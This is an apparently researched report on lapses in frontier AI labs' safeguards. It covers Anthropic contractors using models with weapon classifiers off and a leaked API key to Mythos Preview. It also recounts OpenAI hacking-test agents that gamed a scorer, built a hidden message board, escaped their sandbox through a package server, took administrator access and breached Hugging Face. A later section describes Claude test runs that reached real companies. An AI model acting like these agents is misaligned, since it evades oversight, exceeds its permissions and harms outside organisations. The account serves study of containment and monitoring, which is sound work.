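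The argument for excluding states considers what a state could do with the model, but not what happens if the state's copy reaches someone else. The ASL-3 standard was mainly meant to keep the weights from groups such as small terrorist organizations, which would not need to break into Anthropic if they could download or buy a copy that a government had stolen.

Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a state steals the weights, and a 10% chance that it later loses or shares them. The chance of a leak by this route is then 0.5%. If the attackers within scope also have a combined 0.5% chance of succeeding, the excluded route roughly doubles the chance of a leak. These numbers are invented, but the result depends on how likely a state is to lose or share stolen weights, and Anthropic's argument includes no estimate of that.

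There are good reasons to put that chance well below one. A government that stole a valuable model would want to hide the theft and keep the model from rivals, and it would not want terrorists to have a biological weapon. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, though a group could rent the hardware or pay for access to a leaked copy hosted by someone else. But governments do lose control of dangerous software. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world.

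An employee has fewer reasons than a government to keep stolen weights private, and may want to sell them or publish them in protest. The possibility of a leak therefore weakens the case for excluding insiders from a threat model more than the case for excluding states.

States may also want a model for purposes other than the weapons the policy covers. Version 2.2 set no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic placed under "ongoing assessment", so a model could have become very useful to a state's hackers without triggering stronger security. In August 2026, offensive cyber was still not among the company's four threat models. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, found that offensive cyber drove more of the changes in that month's risk report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security.

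AI research has a similar gap. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states only when a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years' growth in effective computing power into one. A model somewhat below that threshold could still help a rival state catch up. Anthropic tested whether a state's own weapons programme would gain much from the model. Its argument therefore holds for that question but does not cover these other uses.

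### RAND's security levels

Version 2.2 listed a report by RAND, an American research organisation, among the guidance Anthropic would follow where appropriate. The report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. SL3 should withstand organised cybercrime and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states and similar institutions, and SL5 should withstand their top-priority operations. RAND expected protection against the most capable attackers to take years of further investment.

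Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are easy to confuse, but they treat insiders differently. A participant in the discussion of Habryka's post quoted RAND's statement that a key goal of SL3 is "reducing the risks from insider threats". From May 2025, ASL-3 covered only insiders without access, who are the least able to steal anything. It matched SL3 more closely on outsiders. It is unclear from RAND's report whether cloud staff count as insiders. The quoted sentence gives company employees as an example, which suggests that there are other kinds of insiders, but the same participant found that almost every other passage on insider threats mentions only employees.

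RAND's scale describes how strong an attack a company's defences can resist, while Anthropic based its exclusions on what an attacker would gain from the model. A company can argue without contradiction that a weak model does not need SL3, but it should not then suggest that its security is equivalent to SL3.

### What version 3 says about insiders

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version required particular safeguards at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it made the change because one developer's restraint does little for the world if less careful competitors carry on.

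Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says that the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer lists which attackers are in or out of scope, or defines basic and sophisticated insiders. Readers have to consult the 2025 documents to learn whom those protections were designed to stop.

Anthropic's recommendations for AI that can automate the work of large research teams now cover insiders. A developer of such AI should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not use it to cause catastrophic harm much more easily. The controls would have to bind employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", and should also cover anyone who secretly modifies a model or uses internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. To protect against outsiders,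 Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

This is much broader than the 2025 footnote, but it is a recommendation, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. Under an exemption, companies that accept a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the large cloud companies joined such a regime, Anthropic would have something close to the explicit exemption that Habryka had asked for.

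Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The old policy gave critics a firmer standard because it listed the attackers in scope. Without that list, Habryka could not have accused Anthropic of a breach. But Karnofsky had concluded from that dispute that including so much detail was probably a mistake, because nobody can be confident years ahead about which controls will matter most.

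Anthropic's plan for insiders relies on monitoring. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centres, as it builds more of its own. It has also made a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had put less work into the physical security that these environments need.

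These are public goals rather than binding commitments. The timing is tight because the monitoring is due at the beginning of 2027, and Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as then. Monitoring may also catch a thief only after he has copied the files, so it works best alongside controls that can stop him beforehand, such as the second person's approval.

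### Thefts, leaks and intrusions so far

The clearest insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI supercomputers. He had begun uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, while building ties with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

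Ding took designs, not weights, so the case does not show that an insider can remove a large model unnoticed. Limits on outgoing data help protect weights because the files are so large, but they would hardly slow the theft of a few hundred documents. Still, Ding had legitimate access, and in convicting him of espionage the jury found that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. An engineer in a job like his may well have access to systems that process weights, in which case Anthropic's 2025 standard would have put him out of scope.

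The known leaks of model weights began with people outside the developer. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither company had guarded these weights as Anthropic says it guards Claude's. Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had distributed quite openly, and neither leak led to a known catastrophe. But the leaks show that weights can get out through someone at another organisation who received them legitimately, which is a reason to specify whether a standard covers such people.

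There is less evidence of successful state attacks on AI companies. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a group it suspected was based in China had sent its employees emails carrying malware, and that the attempt had failed.

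No public case yet shows a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because a careful attacker can copy the weights without the company noticing, and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it.

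## Contract workers who train and test the models

Someone whose job lets them talk to a model with the filters off can misuse it without stealing its weights. AI companies hire many outsiders for jobs that involve talking to their models, because training and testing a language model takes a lot of human judgement.

In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a worker compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Other workers rate answers for safety or red-team the model, which means trying to make it misbehave.

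Anthropic finds these workers through vendors such as Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and scientists to train models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor pays its contractors a total of more than $2 million a day, according to breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026).

A short passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 commits the company to platforms that pay fairly, keep workplaces safe and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. These are reasonable promises to people who may spend their days reading disturbing text. But the passage does not mention harm that a worker might do with the model.

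### Eleven months without filters

When Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, it exempted some users whose legitimate work required unfiltered answers. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, complied with company policy and kept its information secure. Anthropic listed abuse of these exemptions among the ways someone might get help with a weapon, but considered it unlikely given its safeguards.

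Anthropic's contractors had the same exemption from the classifiers, but without the vetting. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms that contractors use to give feedback, The Next Web reported, citing the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in that time, an average of more than 2,600 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

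The cause was a flag, a setting that determines how the software handles a request. Anthropic had meant this one only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. The filters were off for eleven months, and anyone looking at the review queue during that time would have been unable to tell this from good behaviour.

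Red-teamers sometimes need the filters off, because they learn little about whether the model itself refuses a dangerous request if a classifier blocks the exchange first. Someone comparing two summaries of a news article doesn't need unfiltered answers about pathogens, but the flag turned the filters off for both tasks.

Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to its vendors. It later found that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the threat from people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In a footnote, the company conceded that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

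In effect, the software treated 50,000 people as insiders, many times the number in the dispute over cloud staff. They could only use the models, not copy the weights, but nobody had screened them to the standard for insiders. The vendors might have checked more carefully if they had known how much depended on their checks. Anthropic could hardly have told them, because it had not noticed the gap itself, so nobody was responsible for the risk.

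Members of the public faced a much harder task. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The answers they got were also usually less detailed than those of an unguarded model. The company offered up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak for the newer classifiers. These defenses against jailbreaks did not stop a contractor, who could get past the classifiers without one.

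He would still have had to get past the model's training to refuse, which no flag can switch off. He would also have had to know that his account had no filters. But the danger probably grew over the eleven months the flag was in place, because Anthropic's models improved during that time.

### What the transcripts could show

Reading the raw transcripts was the only way to find out what had happened. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people had sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

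They found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The length of the conversations matters because Anthropic's threat model has assumed since May 2025 that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Anthropic called this choice provisional at the time, and acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan from a brief session and carry it out without further help. Its reassurance about the contractors therefore depends on also excluding brief use from the threat model.

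In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use is probably more dangerous than a single conversation. But he points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, and one conversation could be enough to get him past them.

A contractor could also have split a long project across many short conversations that each looked harmless. The average of 2,600 exchanges per person is far above the "dozens" in the threat model. A search that judges each message or transcript separately could miss such a pattern. Anthropic has recognised this problem with biological weapons. According to the independent commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because work on such a weapon may become visible only across many requests.

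The red-teaming transcripts leave the most room for doubt. Red-teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions, so a real attacker among them would have left similar transcripts, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could have got that job. If one of the 378 transcripts had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have missed it 92% of the time. If there had been ten, the sample would have missed all of them 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken modest effort, though Anthropic might not have been able to tell from the text alone why someone asked a question. It could have learned more by checking who wrote the worst transcripts.

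Even so, harm seems unlikely, mainly because so few people want to build such a weapon. Suppose one adult in a million wants to and could use the model's help to do it. A random group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including such a person, who would still have to find the gap, get useful answers and build the weapon. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the calculation fails if an attacker knew about the gap and applied for the job because of it.

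### The corrected rating

In its February 2026 risk report, nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because of the classifiers and the vetting of exempt users. In August it wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised the rating to "low".

This is the clearest case of an unstated exclusion. Critics could dispute the footnote on sophisticated insiders, but an outsider who read in February that Anthropic vetted its exempt users had no way to know that tens of thousands of other people were also exempt.

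No one at Anthropic had assessed the risk from contractors and found it small, either. The company interprets its standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm and allowing less protection on unlikely ones. That is a sensible way to limit the work, but someone has to consider a path before deciding that it needs less protection.

The February rating depended on the assumption that only vetted people could use the protected models without classifiers, and that assumption had been false since May 2025. Better estimates of how well the classifiers resisted jailbreaks would not have fixed the rating, because those estimates covered only traffic that passed through the classifiers.

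The original rating also carried over into at least one later document. Anthropic's April assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, still described the risk as "very low but not negligible", according to *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of the assessment. By 30 June, the wording had changed to "low but still not negligible" in the Sonnet 5 system card, but for the reasons Anthropic referred readers to its most recent risk report, the February one, which gave the lower rating. The company publicly explained the correction on 14 August.

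Mowshowitz notes that "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions, so the size of the correction is unclear. More importantly, Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" elsewhere in its safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and he objects that such mistakes last so long and affect so much traffic. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided them altogether instead of finding a jailbreak.

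### The API key and Mythos Preview

A second failure on the same platforms involved deliberate misuse. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work.

One of these was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but withheld from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks (The Next Web, 2026). The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, with no biological classifiers running.

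Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it from a tip and closed the route the same day, but the contractors had already had access for weeks. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys, particularly keys from organisations exempt from the classifiers. These firms can find keys that thieves offer for sale, but they are less likely to find one that a few contractors keep for themselves.

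Anthropic describes the incident in the chemical and biological weapons section of its August report because the report has no chapter on hacking. Mowshowitz considers biological misuse unlikely in this case and would worry most about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the stolen answers and gets some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

This may be the incident behind Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. Bloomberg's source said that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that they did not use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic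 said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread further.

The press accounts and Anthropic's report match on the dates, the model and access through a vendor. But the press described a group that used one contractor's credentials, while Anthropic's report describes several contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key, so these could be two separate incidents. If they are the same, some of the people using Mythos Preview may not have worked for a vendor, and even perfect vetting of contractors would not have covered them.

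### The breach at Mercor

SiliconANGLE reported that the forum users located the model by combining the contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor. According to breached.company, those details revealed Anthropic's naming format, which let the group guess the model's web address.

Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was one of thousands of organisations affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests between applications and AI models. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen about four terabytes of Mercor's data.

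If these accounts are right, the intruders used a contractor's login to get in and a naming format to find the restricted models. Each weakness may have seemed minor because it was less useful without the other. Mercor could reasonably have treated the naming format as less sensitive than its contractors' personal data. Anthropic was better placed to see the combined risk, but only if it counted its vendors' systems as part of its own attack surface.

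Because Mercor also worked for OpenAI and Meta, the breach may have exposed information about their projects too. According to The Next Web, no rival has published a comparable account of failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The lack of published accounts does not show whether rivals' filters cover contractors. A developer could easily test this by using an ordinary contractor's account on each platform to send a request that its classifiers should block, then checking that the attempt appears in the log.

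## Shared software inside OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI deliberately switches off its filters when it measures how well a model can hack, whereas Anthropic's contractors used unfiltered models because of a mistaken setting. As in red-teaming, the filters would hide what the model itself can do. OpenAI needs to know this to decide which safeguards a released version should have, as it explains in its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's hacking tests, ExploitGym, gives the model a program with a security flaw and asks it to build a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

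The safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on the sandbox. During ExploitGym the model is supposed to attack software, and nothing filters what it does, so the test is safe only if the model can reach only its practice targets. If that assumption fails, a model that is already attacking software can reach other people's systems, so P(harm | not A) in the earlier formula is high.

OpenAI could still have monitored the model during these tests, because a monitor that only observes doesn't change the test score the way a classifier that blocks attacks does. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on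 work that could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. OpenAI may have thought that a test that officially had no internet access needed less monitoring. If so, the sandbox and the decision not to monitor both depended on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet, and OpenAI had no second safeguard when that assumption failed.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. It later found that these could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. They might also lower the score, so OpenAI had a better reason to leave them out.

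### The package server

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI set up for a single run. The ExploitGym containers had no direct connection to the internet. But most programs depend on packages of ready-made code, which programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI therefore gave the agents access to Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that fetches packages and keeps copies of them. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own server inside the research environment. The agents could connect to this server, which had access to the internet.

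In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment a "highly isolated environment" where models could use the network only to install packages. Artifactory, the package server, was there for that purpose, but a flaw in it could let someone use it for other things. OpenAI's trust boundary treated Artifactory as trusted and the agents as needing checks, although the agents sending it requests included models whose task was to break software. Rescorla and Korver had warned in 2003 that networks that look disconnected may still be connected.

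Many workloads also used the same Artifactory login. Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by two staff of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. Agents that were meant to work alone could see traces of what others had downloaded. In OpenAI's tests, this connected containers that were designed to be isolated from one another, though it would hardly matter in an ordinary software company, where colleagues may know which packages others install.

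Sharing a server also makes agents harder to contain. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its container. If they cannot communicate, about ten would be expected to escape, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99%. But if a shared server lets them leave one another messages, the first to escape can tell all the rest how to do it.

### From May to the restart on 7 July

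The earliest known file that an agent wrote to the server dates from 20 April 2026. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared login alone, without any security flaw, let agents communicate between separate containers, which had been assumed to be impossible.

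On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. This disproved the assumption that the server would give agents only packages. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload, which had web access through a separate controlled service, found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository and a small relay application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the break-in, but its models were using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

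On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another unknown flaw to get from the shared login to administrator access. They created administrator accounts for themselves and, over the following days, installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. The design had relied on the shared login keeping its limited permissions.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The alert had worked, but the assumption that a person who received such a warning would halt the test was wrong.

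The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and built a new server, which also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders in June.

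The restart was based on the assumption that closing the known holes had made Artifactory trustworthy again. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new server came online, agents reached the public internet through it. Agents also soon built a new message board. They ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were available. Rebuilding the server removed the old messages but not anything the model had learned from them.

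### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July an agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and the agents used it to launch attacks elsewhere. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

OpenAI had relied on its test environment to contain failures, but between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

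Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face could not identify who was running the system or which model it used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring again flagged unusual activity on Artifactory. That day, agents also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The test environment's design had no reliable way to alert OpenAI that its tests had attacked another company. OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, when responders discovered Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already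 replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

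Some of these tasks were probably impossible. METR notes that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw allows an attack at all, so the benchmark's developers may include broken tasks by accident. The research model behind most of the incident was poorly suited to such tasks because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. The company also let agents reason for very long periods to measure their full ability, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find and use the message board.

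Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, OpenAI told an agent to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but gave it no tool for setting the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later found in its training records that this kind of probing had increased during a run that helped produce the research model.

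OpenAI describes the cause as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. The combination may have been hard to foresee, but its parts were fairly common. OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to be persistent, tasks that were never solved made up over a fifth of the test, and the misuse of Artifactory in May had also begun with tasks that agents could not complete.

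About 1,200 agents used the main message board, by METR's count, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack that breached Hugging Face. In July OpenAI said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

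To include the attack on Hugging Face in a threat model, an analyst would have needed to ask what an agent might believe it could gain. An analyst who asked only what an agent could actually gain could have correctly answered "nothing" and left the attack out of scope. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but there were too many agents on the board for a few refusals to stop it.

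### Who bore the cost

Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, hire outside forensic specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which created a little work for people who had nothing to do with the test.

Hugging Face's investigators had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because logs of an attack look much like an attack. They then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on Hugging Face's own machines. The commercial safeguards had hindered the cleanup after a test in which OpenAI switched off its own safeguards to measure its models.

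The agents also used someone's account on another platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They found the credentials in a public archive and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the platform beyond that account. A Modal customer was worse affected, since the agents ran commands in its application and launched attacks on Hugging Face from it. Modal said its platform was not compromised. OpenAI also found two accounts on other services that the agents had read but not otherwise used.

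These outsiders also had security weaknesses. People had left credentials in public, the Modal application required no login, and Hugging Face's dataset software had flaws that a human criminal could have exploited. Hugging Face later wrote in a post-mortem, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". This is a good reason for companies to fix such weaknesses, but it does not make them responsible for containing OpenAI's tests. None of them was a risk owner, because none knew the tests could reach it.

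Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to help build cyber defences, and for details of the hack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders use its models for security work. Other Artifactory users did benefit from the incident. JFrog's release notes, which Willison links to, credit OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities.

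### The threat "at the time"

In its technical report, OpenAI defends the design by writing that the controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". This defense has some merit. The agents relied on flaws that JFrog itself did not know about, and no company can find every flaw in the software it buys. OpenAI had tested the sandbox. In a July account of a more persistent model that "often kept trying", OpenAI wrote that its earlier models would stop when they met a barrier. There was also no known precedent for hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody had asked for.

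Even in April, though, the defence was weaker for hacking tests than for other work. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, so a high score is a reason to doubt that ordinary software can contain it. OpenAI could not have known which flaw in Artifactory a model would find, but it could have planned for one, for example by limiting the server's outgoing connections to a short list of approved sites. It has since adopted this kind of restriction, which does not require knowing the flaw in advance.

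By the end of May, people at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages. By 27 June, responders knew that an ExploitGym run was using Artifactory to move around the network, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken control of the server. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the tests with Artifactory still connecting the agents to the outside. Its understanding of the threat should by then have included all of the earlier events, so the defence doesn't hold for the decision to restart.

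The on-call staff deserve some sympathy for 27 June, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test may look like it is doing its job. The compromise they found on 5 July was much less ambiguous, but by then what people knew was scattered among teams, and the people deciding on the restart did not have all of it. In the terms of the six tests, people at OpenAI noticed that the assumption had failed, but no risk owner acted on this.

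OpenAI concedes part of this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day it used "should", which seems fairer.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run, which nobody did on 27 June.

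Outsiders have checked little of what OpenAI knew and when. The company let researchers from METR and Redwood work on its premises for a total of six days, but it limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response were out of scope. The account of the May warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone, though much of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it more credible.

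### Fixes, and another escape in September

OpenAI cut the research containers off from Artifactory on 20 July and later removed it from that environment. In its new design, OpenAI assumes that any single workload, server or supporting service may be compromised, so services like Artifactory are in effect now subject to checks. High-risk code must run inside virtual machines, which isolate it more strictly from the host computer, and two independent layers of network controls limit what it can reach. Such workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service for certain tasks.

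OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the incident. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June more directly than any change to the network, because it makes stopping the default. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely.

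These changes delayed OpenAI's training. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. Models from other developers, including Anthropic, had also reached outside systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

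On 20 September another research model reached a public chatbot from its test environment. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model was an agent practising search tasks and was supposed to see only a stored, offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up. OpenAI wrote that its safety case had relied on the model having no way to reach the live internet, and on monitoring to catch it if it found one.

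The assumption about internet access had already failed in May and July, and this agent had found a different way around it. OpenAI responded much better this time. It stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Its incident report also named the failed assumption. Because the safety case had stated that assumption, OpenAI could tell which of the safety case's conclusions no longer held. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed.

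Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, now in offline environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Checking that no internet connection exists is easier than checking that a filter blocks every misuse of one. But the check has to cover every service the agents can reach, because the ExploitGym containers also had no direct internet connection.

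## Tests run with an outside company

Anthropic runs some of its hacking tests in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several leading developers. Outside evaluators offer more varied tests than a developer could build, and their assessments don't come from the company selling the model. But the argument that a test is safe then depends on two organisations. Anthropic supplied the prompt and the model, with its usual filters off, while Irregular supplied the machines that were supposed to contain the model. If each company assumes the other is isolating the model, it may not be isolated at all.

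This came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results of that search.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude went online and broke into the systems of real organisations. According to the prompts, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a connection was open.

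The six runs made up three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application.

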